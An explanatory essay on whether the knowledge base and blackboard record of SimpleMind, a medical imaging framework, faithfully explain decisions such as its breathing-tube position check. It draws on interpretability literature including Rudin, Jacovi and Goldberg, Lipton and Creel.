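# Whether the knowledge base and working memory of a vision system explain its decisions

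## Knowledge bases, working memory and explanations in vision systems

Some computer vision systems pair neural networks, which find patterns in pixels, with two parts that a person can read. One is a knowledge base, a stored description of what a certain kind of image should contain and how its parts relate. The other is a working memory, where the software records each intermediate result as it processes an image. Most of these systems analyse medical scans. Their builders argue that the readable parts let a doctor see the grounds for a decision instead of taking it on trust. It is harder to establish whether these parts really explain the decision.

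A patient who cannot breathe unaided may need an endotracheal tube, a breathing tube passed into the windpipe. Its tip should lie 5 cm, give or take 2 cm, above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides into the two main airways of the lungs. Intensive care staff check this with frequent chest X-rays. Choi, Wahi-Anwar and Brown (2022), in *SimpleMind Adds Thinking to Deep Neural Networks*, describe a software framework that can do this check. For a well-placed tube, the software draws a permitted zone above the carina, finds the tip inside it and colours the result green. They write that this picture amounts to the system "explaining why it thinks the position is correct". The reason shown is that the tip lies in the permitted zone.

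A doctor learns both the verdict and the rule behind it from that sentence, and anyone can compare the rule with the medical literature and dispute it. The sentence also implies that the software located the tip and the carina, but it doesn't explain how the neural networks did so. The software compares two estimates of the carina's position, one from a network trained to find the carina and one from the lower end of the windpipe as outlined by another network. If the estimates disagree, the software reports that it cannot reliably identify the carina. But if both estimates landed on the same wrong spot, the sentence would read the same, and the explanation would be wrong about the patient even if the distance between the two marked points was correct.

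### Networks, knowledge bases and blackboards

A neural network is a long series of calculations that turns the brightness values of an image into an output, such as a map of the pixels that probably belong to a kidney. Developers supply examples that people have labelled instead of writing rules for recognising kidneys. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the labels. The trained network can be very accurate, but nobody can read its weights as reasons. Networks also make errors that no anatomist would make. In one abdominal scan that Choi and colleagues show, the network marked an extra region with no connection to either kidney.

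A knowledge base can rule out that kind of error because it holds the facts that an anatomist would appeal to. SimpleMind stores these facts as a semantic network, a representation that Ross Quillian described in 1968 for work on language. Despite the name, it is not a neural network. Each node stands for a concept, such as "left kidney" or "spine", and each link for a relation between concepts. People write the nodes and links in text files. The left kidney's file requires a region that the neural network has marked, that does not overlap bone, that typically lies 5 to 10 cm left of the spine and that is roughly level with the right kidney. When the neural network marks several candidate regions, a separate program measures each one and keeps the best match.

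These expectations can be matters of degree. For the abdomen, the knowledge base assigns the cross-sectional area *A* a confidence of 0 at 100 cm² or less, 1 at 500 cm² or more, and (*A* − 100)/400 in between, so an area of 300 cm² scores 0.5. A radiologist can read these limits and dispute them, but cannot do the same with the neural network's weights, which SimpleMind stores alongside the written attributes. Only part of such a knowledge base is therefore human-readable, and the unreadable part handles most of the image recognition.

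The working memory usually goes by the name of blackboard. The image behind the name is a group of specialists around a board, each of whom adds something whenever the others' notes make a contribution possible. In software the specialists are separate programs. They do not call on each other directly; they read the shared record and write their results into it. Draper, Collins and colleagues (1989), in *The Schema System*, set out what one entry contained in their program for interpreting outdoor photographs:

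- the class of object, such as "road"
- a pointer to the program that posted the entry
- links to entries for the object's parts, or for the larger object it belongs to
- the portions of the image that the entry accounts for
- a confidence value

A program looking for stop signs could read the road's position from the board and use it to decide where to search, even if the program that found the road had already finished.

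A blackboard is a more credible explanation of a decision than an ordinary commentary, because later programs take its entries as input, which makes the entries part of the process they describe. The trace of a decision consists of these intermediate results and the rules applied to them, but it can still be incomplete. The Schema System split its memory into one global blackboard and many local ones, so the shared record left out whatever each program had worked out locally. When a neural network supplies an entry, the blackboard records only the output, not the computation that produced it.

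The first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system that evolved between 1971 and 1976, according to Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. It handled connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly. According to Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, its blackboard held the intermediate states of the problem and passed messages that set other programs to work. Neither function involves explaining anything to a user. Explanation was a prominent aim of rule-based medical expert systems such as MYCIN, which advised on antimicrobial drugs and could cite the rules behind its advice. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but concluded more than a decade later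 that it represented what three doctors knew. In vision, the VISIONS project at the University of Massachusetts began as a blackboard system, first reported in 1978 and refined for another eleven years. Draper, Hanson and Riseman (1996), in *Knowledge-Directed Vision*, say this line of work stalled because the image-processing procedures of the time were too weak and nobody had properly solved the problem of deciding which procedure to run when. Writing the knowledge down was also slow, with about twenty objects for road scenes taking one person a month and a half. The resulting knowledge was brittle. The model of a house included windows with shutters, and the builders had to loosen it when they met a picture of a house without any. Neural networks have since supplied much of the recognition that VISIONS lacked, and SimpleMind uses them under a written model of the older kind.

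### Faithful and plausible explanations

Transparency by design means building a system so that people can inspect the steps that produce its decisions. The tube checker is meant as an example, since its program includes a step that compares the tip with the zone. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision. In medical imaging, it is commonly a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most.

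Whether an explanation is designed into a system or produced post hoc does not settle whether it is sound. In *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024) recount a case in which post-hoc heatmaps revealed that a chest X-ray model relied on the markers showing which side of the picture is left and which is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a method inherently interpretable is "merely a claim" until someone has verified it. They want researchers to hold such systems to the same tests as post-hoc methods.

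The tests depend on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the process that led to the decision, and plausible ones, which convince people. In an example from *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a heatmap for pneumonia is plausible if it highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. The heatmap that lit up the left and right markers was faithful, if the model did depend on them, but no doctor would accept it as a reason for a diagnosis. It was useful because it showed the developers a fault.

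The more dangerous mismatch is an explanation that is convincing but wrong. A heatmap may highlight a tumour even though changes to that part of the image barely affect the model's prediction. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested for this in a model that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed small patches of each scan, starting with those a heatmap ranked as most important, and tracked the model's confidence. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. In the malignant case they show, all the heatmaps tied to a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion. Across the test scans, however, the average area was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.417 for the related method HiResCAM, compared with 0.512 when patches were removed in random order. A radiologist could not have seen these differences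 by looking at the heatmaps.

The same experiment shows that the results depend on how patches are hidden. The figures above come from blocking patches inside the model's own computation. When the researchers painted the patches black instead, random order scored 0.355 and every heatmap method scored within about 0.01 of it, so the test hardly separated the methods anymore. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that, in general, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

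The tests can still separate better explanations from worse ones. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran three checks on heatmaps from medical vision-language models, which process images and text together. It tested whether the heatmap overlapped the finding better than it overlapped control boxes placed elsewhere, whether it matched outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one check, while the classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Only the last check directly tests what drives the output, since a heatmap can match a radiologist's outline even when the model bases its answer on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, and that the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task.

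### Four questions about a recorded decision

For a system with a knowledge base and a blackboard, "does the record explain the decision?" runs several different things together. It helps to ask them separately:

1. Did the recorded steps produce the decision?
2. Do the recorded labels mean what they say?
3. Does the reader understand the steps and labels correctly?
4. Does the reader catch more of the system's errors because of them?

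A yes to any one of these leaves the next one open, and the breathing tube is enough to see why.

Suppose an engineer changes the tip's height on the blackboard from 5 cm above the carina to 9 cm. Researchers call such a change an intervention. If the verdict stays at "correct", the recorded height played no part in it, and the explanation doesn't describe how the system reached its verdict. If the verdict switches to an alert, the recorded height does drive the decision, but it may still not be the tip's height above the carina. The networks that locate the carina learned from example X-rays, and they might have learned to mark something that usually goes with it, such as a point at a fixed distance below the collarbones. In most patients that would be close enough. In a patient with unusual anatomy, the two estimates of the carina could agree on the wrong place. The program would then measure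 from there and apply its rule correctly, and its record would show every step accurately but label the wrong point as the carina.

Even when the labels are right, a doctor can read too much into them. "Tip in the permitted zone" describes only the position of a tube, but a hurried reader might take the green overlay to mean that the whole X-ray is clear, with no collapsed lung. A doctor might also mistake the stated reason for a second opinion. The verdict and the reason both depend on where the software located the tip and the carina, so the reason cannot confirm that it located them correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts tend to put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations that don't guarantee it.

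A doctor who reads the record correctly may still miss a mistake. To notice that the system has misplaced the carina, the doctor has to find it on the X-ray. The best argument for showing the record is that it points to the place worth checking. But a doctor who understands the rule and finds it sensible may feel that the checking has been done. The record would then increase over-reliance, the acceptance of a system's output when it is wrong. Which effect is larger probably depends on the time available and the quality of the image, and only experiments with doctors can measure it.

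An explanation can help users without showing how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text-reading system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found a related gap in experiments on image models. It examined training methods that use explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training images. More plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on shortcuts, and the models selected for robustness did not automatically give more plausible explanations. If doctors in a hospital trial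 caught more misplaced tubes with the record on the screen, that would be a good reason to keep it there, but it would not settle whether the record describes how the software decided.

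## How one system checks a breathing tube and records its reasoning

SimpleMind, the framework behind the breathing-tube checker, comes from a medical imaging centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The journal paper on it, *SimpleMind* (Choi, Wahi-Anwar and colleagues, 2023), appeared four months after the technical report. *Implementing Trustworthy AI in Real-world Medical Imaging using the SimpleMind Software Environment* (Brown, Wahi-Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of the checker that intensive care doctors at UCLA used. These papers give enough detail to follow a decision from the text files to the message on a doctor's screen.

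### From text files to a filled blackboard

A developer lists the nodes in one file, one to a line, and then writes a text file for each node. Each line of a node's file sets one attribute, using a vocabulary that programmers can extend. The attribute "PartOf" takes only the name of another node, while "RightOf" takes a name and an expected distance. An attribute that names another node creates a link to it. The kidney application has nodes for the abdomen, dense bone, the spine and each kidney. Another node runs a neural network to mark everything in the scan that is probably kidney.

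When a scan arrives, one of SimpleMind's programs, which the builders call agents, reads these files and sets up the blackboard. It creates a Solution Element for each node, an entry that will collect all the results about one object but at this stage holds only expectations. The agent also converts left, right, above and below into distances between centroids, the average positions of all the points in a region. On the blackboard, "left of the spine" therefore means only that the distance between two centroids falls within a range of millimetres, which is narrower than its meaning in a radiologist's report.

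The software then works through the entries one at a time. A scheduling agent calculates what share of each object's features the software can already measure, given the objects found so far, and picks the object with the highest share. If the software could measure three of the left kidney's four features and both of the spine's two, the agent would pick the spine first. Because the order isn't fixed in advance, an object missing from the scan doesn't halt the process.

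In the files that Choi and colleagues print in the technical report, each kidney's node refers to the other kidney. Under the scheduling rule, one kidney has to go first, before the other's position is on the blackboard, so the comparison of their heights can apparently constrain only the second. Someone who read the two text files without knowing this rule would assume that the check worked in both directions.

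For each object, the software goes through the same steps:

1. A reasoning agent works out a search area from the positions of objects already on the blackboard.
2. A segmentation agent, usually a neural network, marks pixels within that area. Each patch of touching pixels becomes a candidate region.
3. A reasoning agent measures every candidate and compares the measurements with the expectations.
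4. The best match becomes the object, and later steps can use its position. If no candidate meets the expectations, the software can reject them all and leave the object unfound.

Activation scores, rather than a master script, determine the order in which the agents run. Each agent has a function that calculates its score from the current contents of the blackboard, mainly from whether the data it needs are there. The agent with the highest score runs and writes its result to the blackboard, and the cycle repeats until every score is zero.

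Later steps depend on earlier entries, so a wrong entry for the spine shifts the search area for a kidney. Choi and colleagues present this dependence as an advantage for the user, who can trace a search area back to the relations that produced it and notice a mistaken assumption. They also write that rejecting poor candidates avoids propagating errors, which is true of the errors the software rejects. But a wrong region that meets all the expectations stays on the blackboard and introduces errors into every later search area that depends on it.

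### Choosing between two candidate kidneys

A choice between candidates can be worked out by hand. Each expectation is a fuzzy membership function, a sliding scale of confidence like the one for the abdomen's area. The file gives the function's corner points, and straight lines join them. For the height difference between the two kidneys, the points are (−100, 0), (−30, 1), (30, 1) and (100, 0), with the first number in millimetres. Confidence is 1 for a difference of up to 30 mm in either direction, then falls steadily to 0 at 100 mm. For volume, the points are (0, 0) and (150, 1), with the first number in cubic centimetres (cc), so confidence rises in proportion to volume and reaches 1 at 150 cc.

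The software must combine a candidate's several confidences into one. According to Brown and colleagues, the overall confidence is the lowest confidence of any attribute, so a candidate that matches poorly on one attribute gets a low overall confidence even if it matches well on all the others.

Suppose the software has found the right kidney and has two candidates for the left. Both fully satisfy the remaining attributes, such as lying left of the spine and not overlapping bone. The measurements below are invented, but the functions are the published ones.

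| Candidate | Height difference | Confidence | Volume | Confidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 mm | 1 | 120 cc | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 65 mm | 0.5 | 30 cc | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, moved to 40 mm | 40 mm | 0.86 | 120 cc | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Candidate A scores much higher than candidate B. Its volume scores 120/150 = 0.8, which is also its overall score because its height matches perfectly. Candidate B scores (100 − 65)/70 = 0.5 for height and 30/150 = 0.2 for volume.

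In the last row, A lies 20 mm further from the level of the right kidney, at 40 mm. A's confidence for height drops to 60/70, or about 0.86, but volume is still the weaker attribute, so the overall score stays at 0.8. The blackboard would record a different height difference and the same result. Height would lower A's score only beyond 44 mm, and A would lose to B only beyond 86 mm. If the builders had multiplied the confidences instead of taking the lowest, the move to 40 mm would have cut A's score to about 0.69.

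So an attribute can be accurately measured and recorded without affecting the outcome. A doctor who read "height difference 20 mm, confidence 1" might take it as a reason for choosing A, although a somewhat worse match would have led to the same choice. The example also complicates testing a record by intervention. Moving A by 20 mm suggests that height is irrelevant, but moving it by 70 mm, to a height difference of 90 mm, reverses the choice. Each intervention shows only the effect of a change of that size, with the other values as they are.

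Readers can calculate the 44 mm and 86 mm limits from the file and the measurements, but they have to do it themselves. A list of measurements and confidences doesn't make it obvious which attribute determined the choice, and it's even less obvious how much the others could have changed before the choice did.

The written rules also change results on real scans. Choi and colleagues compared the kidney application with the same kind of neural network working alone. The Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with a reference outline to 1 for a perfect match, rose only from 0.878 to 0.881 with the rules. The average Hausdorff distance fell from 46.4 mm to 30.7 mm. This distance reflects the worst mismatch between two outlines, so a single stray patch far from the kidney can make it large. (The journal article attaches the two distances to the wrong systems, although its text describes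 a reduction.) These results would be expected if the rules removed stray patches and left the network's outline of the kidney mostly unchanged. They are good evidence that the rules have an effect, but an average over many scans can't show which rule mattered in any one of them.

### The tube checker's rules and messages

For breathing tubes, the builders had a practical reason to write a rule instead of training a network to recognise misplacement. Misplaced tubes are uncommon, so examples are hard to collect, but the medical literature already gives the correct position. Four neural networks find the anatomy and the tube: one outlines the windpipe, one marks the carina and two look for the tube. The developers trained them on 1,488 chest X-rays from intensive care patients. The knowledge base covers the rest of the decision:

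- The safe zone is the part of the windpipe that lies 3 to 7 cm above the carina.
- The tip of the tube must lie inside the safe zone.
- The path of the tube must stay within the windpipe, since a tube can enter the oesophagus by mistake.
- The tube is in the correct position only if the tip and the path both pass.

The tube's height above the carina is a difference in vertical position on the image, so measuring it depends on locating the carina. One node holds the carina network's estimate of that location, another holds an estimate from the windpipe outline, and a third checks that the two correspond and produces a refined position. Choi and colleagues contrast this check, which can report failure, with a neural network that always gives an output and can fail without reporting it.

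The version in the hospital could display three messages, which Brown and colleagues define as follows:

| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "Found" | The tip is in the safe zone |
| "Position Alert" | The tip is outside the safe zone, or the software could not determine the safe zone |
| "Not Found" | The software detected no tube |

"Position Alert" therefore covers two situations. In one, the software has measured the tube's position and found it too high or too low. In the other, it has no measurement, perhaps because the two estimates of the carina disagreed. The message does not show which case applies, although the blackboard does. Combining the cases is defensible as a precaution, because a doctor should look at the X-ray either way, and the builders designed the checker to miss as few misplaced tubes as possible. But it makes the alert a poor explanation, because a doctor who takes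 it to mean "the tube is in the wrong place" will sometimes mistake a failed measurement for a finding. "Found" has a similar but smaller problem. It sounds as though the software has merely detected a tube, but it means that the tip is in an acceptable position.

The doctors also saw less than the software recorded. Their display showed an enhanced X-ray with the tube's path and the distance from its tip to the carina drawn over it, in green for a correct position and red for an alert. The developers had made the enhanced image for the neural networks, but kept it in the display because human observers found it useful. The display left out the pictures of the windpipe region and of the tip inside the safe zone, which Brown and colleagues call internal results and say explain why the position is correct. Evidence about how doctors use this display therefore isn't evidence about how they would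 use the full trace.

Before the hospital trial, the developers tested the checker on 512 further X-rays, of which 285 showed a tube. Choi and colleagues report that its detection and outlining of the tube were accurate in 454 of them, or 89 percent. Its alerts were right in 265 of 320 cases, or 83 percent, but this figure is a weaker guide to misplaced tubes than it seems, because "Not Found" counted as an alert and 227 of the images contained no tube. Brown and colleagues give a figure of 42 percent for the earlier testing, and the later hospital trial produced the same figure. The recorded measurements or the regions behind them must therefore sometimes be wrong, so it matters what the trace looks like in those cases.

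### A hypothetical error in the carina's position

In an invented case, the tip of a patient's tube is 8 cm above the carina, 1 cm above the safe zone. The carina network marks a point 2 cm above the true carina. The windpipe network ends its outline 2 cm too early, so the second estimate of the carina's position is the same point.

| | In the trace | In the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the two carina estimates | They correspond | Both are 2 cm too high |
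| Height of the safe zone above the true carina | 3 to 7 cm | 5 to 9 cm |
| Height of the tip above the carina | 6 cm | 8 cm |
| Position of the tube | Correct | Too high |

The software displays "Found" and a green overlay. Its arithmetic is right, it applies the published rule exactly, and the consistency check passes. The verdict did follow from the 6 cm figure, but that figure is not the tip's actual height above the carina. The same error in the other direction would hide a tube that is too deep. If both estimates were 2 cm too low, a tip only 2 cm above the carina would appear to be at a safe 4 cm.

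The cross-check protects less against this if the two estimates tend to go wrong together. Suppose, for illustration, that each is 2 cm too high in 2 percent of X-rays. If the errors were independent, both estimates would be too high in only 0.04 percent of X-rays. But if half of each estimate's errors came from a cause that affects both, both would be too high in at least 1 percent, 25 times as many, and the software would report agreement every time.

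The two networks could fail from a common cause, since they work on the same image and the developers trained them on the same collection of X-rays. Fluid or infection in the lungs can make the area around the carina hazy, which would blur both the fork and the lower end of the windpipe. Haze has caused failures in another system that measures breathing tubes. *FactCheXcker* (2024) reports that radiologists reviewed all 20 of the system's failed measurements, just under 2 percent of the total, and attributed 35 percent of them to a carina obscured by haze. Most of the rest came from misidentifying the tube.

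An error of 2 cm would be unusual but plausible. For a detector other than SimpleMind, *Development of Automatic Endotracheal Tube and Carina Detection* (2022) found an average error of 5.5 mm in the distance between tube and carina. The error was below 15 mm in 92.78 percent of images and 15 mm or more in the remaining 7 percent or so. These results don't show how often SimpleMind's two estimates fail together, and neither does the overall accuracy of the overlay. Measuring that would require comparing both estimates with the true carina on the same X-rays and counting the cases in which they agreed on the wrong place.

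The cross-check is still useful because it reveals errors that affect only one of the two estimates. But a doctor who sees the estimates agree may put too much weight on their agreement.

### The contents of the record

At the end of a run, SimpleMind writes the blackboard to a file. For each object, the file contains the candidate regions, their measurements and the candidate the software selected. A viewer can draw these over the original image, including the rejected candidates, and another tool compiles results from many images into a report. The rules are in the knowledge base, so a reader needs both the file and the knowledge base to reconstruct a decision. With both, a developer could see that a stray patch was rejected because it was too far from the spine, or that the safe zone began 3 cm above a certain point.

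Neither the knowledge base nor the working memory explains why a neural network drew a region where it did. The knowledge base lists how the developers trained each network, down to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the weights. These settings don't identify the features of this X-ray that led the network to mark this point as the carina. The record also doesn't show whether a value carries more information than its name suggests, a problem called concept leakage, which requires separate tests.

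The record also can't contain a region that no agent proposed. If the kidney network misses a kidney, the reasoning agents have nothing to measure, and the expectations in the text file can't supply the missing region. The trace would then show that the software found no suitable kidney, but not whether the patient has only one or the network overlooked the other. As a remedy, Choi and colleagues suggest other segmentation methods, such as picking out pixels by brightness, which can work from the knowledge base with little or no training data. These methods may supply the missing candidate once someone notices that it is missing.

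These gaps affect the two examples differently. A doctor who sees a kidney's outline on a scan can usually judge whether it is roughly right, because the kidney is large. The verdict on the tube depends on an intermediate result that is a single point, in a part of the X-ray that may be hard to read, and an error of 2 cm is enough to reverse the verdict.

### Settings that no expert chose

SimpleMind includes an optimiser that can automatically change the numbers in the knowledge base, including those that describe anatomy, so readers can't assume that a person chose each number for a reason. The optimiser uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It writes each combination of settings as a string of bits, called a chromosome, and measures how well the knowledge base performs with that combination on a set of tuning cases. It keeps the best combinations and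 creates new ones from them by flipping bits and swapping parts between pairs.

A developer lets this search vary a setting by adding a few numbers after its default value. For a learning rate, the file might give the default as "1.0 -2", meaning 1.0 × 10⁻² (0.01). Adding {45, 46, -5, -2} assigns bits 45 and 46 of the chromosome to the exponent. Two bits can encode four values, so the optimiser can try −5, −4, −3 and −2 for the exponent.

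Choi and colleagues ran this search on software that outlines the prostate in MRI scans, using separate neural networks for the whole gland, its apex and its base. Ten generations of 30 chromosomes gave about 300 combinations of settings, which they scored on ten cases. The best combination reached 0.833 on a weighted measure of overlap, compared with 0.78 for settings that a data scientist had tuned by hand. Its learning rates were 0.01 for the whole gland, 0.0001 for the apex and 0.001 for the base. All three values are readable, but the only reason for the 0.0001 is that the combination containing it scored best. Because they chose that combination by its score on the same ten cases, part of the improvement may be luck.

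The origin of an anatomical range matters more than that of a learning rate, because the range might be given to a patient as a reason for a diagnosis. Choi and colleagues point out that when a network becomes more or less accurate, the range of expected distances between its object and another may need to be narrowed or widened. After such an adjustment, a range that looks like a fact about the body would partly reflect the network's accuracy. If a radiologist opened a tuned file and found that the left kidney lies "4 to 12 cm left of the spine", they couldn't tell from the file whether the range was that wide because patients vary or because the network is imprecise.

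The builders see the exposed settings as a safeguard, because a person can inspect the values the search chose and override any that seem to fit the quirks of the tuning cases too closely. This works best where there is an independent standard. A person can check a distance against an anatomy book, but few people could say whether a particular combination of image-processing steps is implausible.

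The objection doesn't apply to the published tube checker. Brown and colleagues state that it did not use the optimiser, and its safe zone of 3 to 7 cm comes from the medical literature. Even the prostate search changed only image processing and learning rates. But the tube checker's safeguard against a misleading rule was its developers' choice for this application. The framework would have let them tune the safe zone too, and the resulting file would have looked much the same.

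### The builders' claim and the evidence for it

Choi and colleagues claim "a high degree of interpretability and explainability" for their system and attribute the two properties to different parts of it. They say the model is interpretable because a person can read what the software requires of each object in the knowledge base and the blackboard's initial expectations. The filled blackboard, they say, makes individual decisions explainable: "A human can know what it was thinking by reviewing the Blackboard contents."

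The claim about the model is largely sound for the written rules, because the text files state them and the worked example shows that a reader can derive consequences from them. It needs qualifying for the neural networks' weights and for any range that the optimiser has changed. The claim about decisions is harder to accept as it stands. The blackboard shows which candidates the software had, how they compared and which one it selected. It doesn't show what led the carina network to its answer, so it is incomplete if "thinking" includes that.

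For the tube checker, the journal article supports the claim with example images from three patients, one with a correctly placed tube, one with the tip too low and one with the tip too high. Each example includes the original X-ray, the windpipe region, the tip relative to the safe zone and the final overlay. The images make it easy to see how the verdict depends on the zone. However, the software reached the right verdict in all three cases, so the examples don't show what an explanation looks like when the software marks the carina in the wrong place.

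The article reports no test of whether readers understood the software's reasoning. The accuracy figures measure how often the software was right, and the survey that Brown and colleagues added asked seven clinicians about usefulness and satisfaction. A direct test would give doctors traces, some with the carina marked correctly and some with it 2 cm off, and ask them which verdicts to trust. A comparison group would see only the message. If the doctors with the full trace caught more of the wrong verdicts without rejecting more of the right ones, the result would support the builders' claim, which example images can't do.

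## Arguments over transparency by design and post-hoc explanation

SimpleMind's builders assume that human-readable software explains its decisions better than a neural network with an explanation added afterwards. The best-known argument for this view is in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which proposes that nobody should use an unreadable model for a serious decision when a readable one performs equally well.

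### Rudin's argument against imitations

Critics of post-hoc explanation mainly object to using a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a user deciding a single case can't tell whether it is one of them. Better imitations reduce the problem, but only complete agreement removes it. At that point, Rudin writes, the explanation "would equal the original model", and the original is no longer needed.

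An explanation can match nearly all of a model's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. They found that race contributed, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. This is a problem for many tests of explanations, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, assume that two models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way.

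Rudin objects to heatmaps for a different reason, since they don't imitate a model. They show which part of an image the network used, but not how it used that part. In one example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Rudin's conclusion that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" applies to a model that imitates the black box, because it makes a prediction for every case and errs wherever it differs from the original. It doesn't apply to every explanation, because a statement can leave out most of a process and still be true. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree. They expect any method to fail on some inputs but suggest that it may still be faithful enough for a group of similar ones. Their conclusion seems better, provided someone can identify in advance the cases where the explanation is reliable.

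Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Readable models are harder to build for images, because a pixel means nothing by itself and a short rule about pixels would make no sense.

### Readable rules on top of a neural network

For images, Rudin recommends a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, called prototypes. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it might compare the bird's head with a typical sparrow's head and its throat with a typical throat. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. To take invented numbers, if the head had a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and the throat a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1, "sparrow" would score 2.3 points. These sums are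 the network's actual calculation. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, and a birdwatcher may not recognise its measure.

SimpleMind divides the work in much the same way. If *x* is the image, *h* is everything the neural networks do and *g* is the written rules, the verdict is *g*(*h*(*x*)). For *g*, the trace shows the rules the software actually applies, so explanation and computation coincide, as Rudin wants. For *h*, the trace contains only the output *h*(*x*), such as the position of a point. Rudin would probably place such a hybrid somewhere on a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained models, but the argument that guarantees faithfulness covers only the rules.

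The limit matters because mistakes rarely begin in the rules. In the tube checker, the rules are just a subtraction and a comparison, and a wrong verdict is much more likely to start with a misplaced landmark. The case for transparency by design is therefore strongest for the part of the system least likely to fail. If the developers added a heatmap to explain how a network found the carina, they would be relying on post-hoc explanation again.

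The division still has an advantage, because it gives the network a narrow task whose answer a doctor can check on the image. A bare "pneumonia, 80 percent" gives the doctor nothing to compare with the image. The broadest systems lack this advantage. Harrison.Rad 1.5 drafts reports on X-rays of most parts of the body, and it was the only system in its developers' comparison to reach the pass standard in a simulated British radiology examination. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied its behaviour in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* using heatmaps, an analysis of its attention and estimates of its confidence. Rudin had not yet come across a serious application that needed a complete black box. A system like this tests that position harder than COMPAS does, because it is hard to imagine written rules for everything a radiologist might report.

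### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that researchers call models interpretable without saying in what sense, and separates three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the method of learning. Training a linear model provably settles on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Researchers still use these categories, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

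In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency for computer programs in general. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, which nobody could discover by reading the code. Creel argues that a system can have any one of these forms without the others.

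The table applies all six senses to a system like SimpleMind.

| Sense | Knowledge base | Blackboard record |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Possible for a small set of rules, but not for the networks | Possible for the rules applied to one image |
| Decomposability | Good for ranges that an expert wrote, weaker for tuned ones | Good for named measurements, if the names are right |
| Algorithmic transparency | Irrelevant to handwritten rules, missing for the networks | None, since it records nothing about training |
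| Functional transparency | Covers the rules, but not what the networks learned | Limited to what one case reveals |
| Structural transparency | Little, since the files don't contain the agents' code | Little, since it holds results rather than code |
| Run transparency | None | Good for the rules, but without the networks' inner steps |

A record can be easy to follow even when the whole system isn't. Lipton notes that a decision tree may grow much faster than the path through it. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions, though any one case answers only ten. Creel warns against treating one path as a substitute for the whole. People would hardly call a program transparent if they could trace only the path that leads straight to an error message. Similarly, a doctor who has followed twenty traces of ordinary tubes may know little about how the software handles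 a patient with unusual anatomy.

Written rules don't guarantee readability either. Lipton thinks an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short list can obscure the reason for a decision. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read off interpretable models may be correct but include irrelevant features. In the earlier kidney example, candidate B's low volume was enough to put it behind candidate A. Citing B's height as well would match the record but add nothing to the reason. The paper proposes using software to compute explanations from which nothing more can be removed.

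A longer record doesn't solve the problem either. Creel points out that someone with a small network's weights and an image could trace the response of every artificial neuron and predict the result. They still wouldn't know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. If SimpleMind's developers copied all those values to the blackboard, the trace would have fewer gaps but be no easier to understand.

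Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and plausible explanations applies to all six senses. There is good reason to think the knowledge base is faithful about the rules, because the software reads those files to run, so they can't fall out of date as the program changes, the way a user manual can. The blackboard's role in later steps is also a reason to expect faithfulness, but not proof of it. Attention weights, which control how much a network uses each part of its input, also take part in the computation, and researchers long regarded them as inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they show why the network produces its output.

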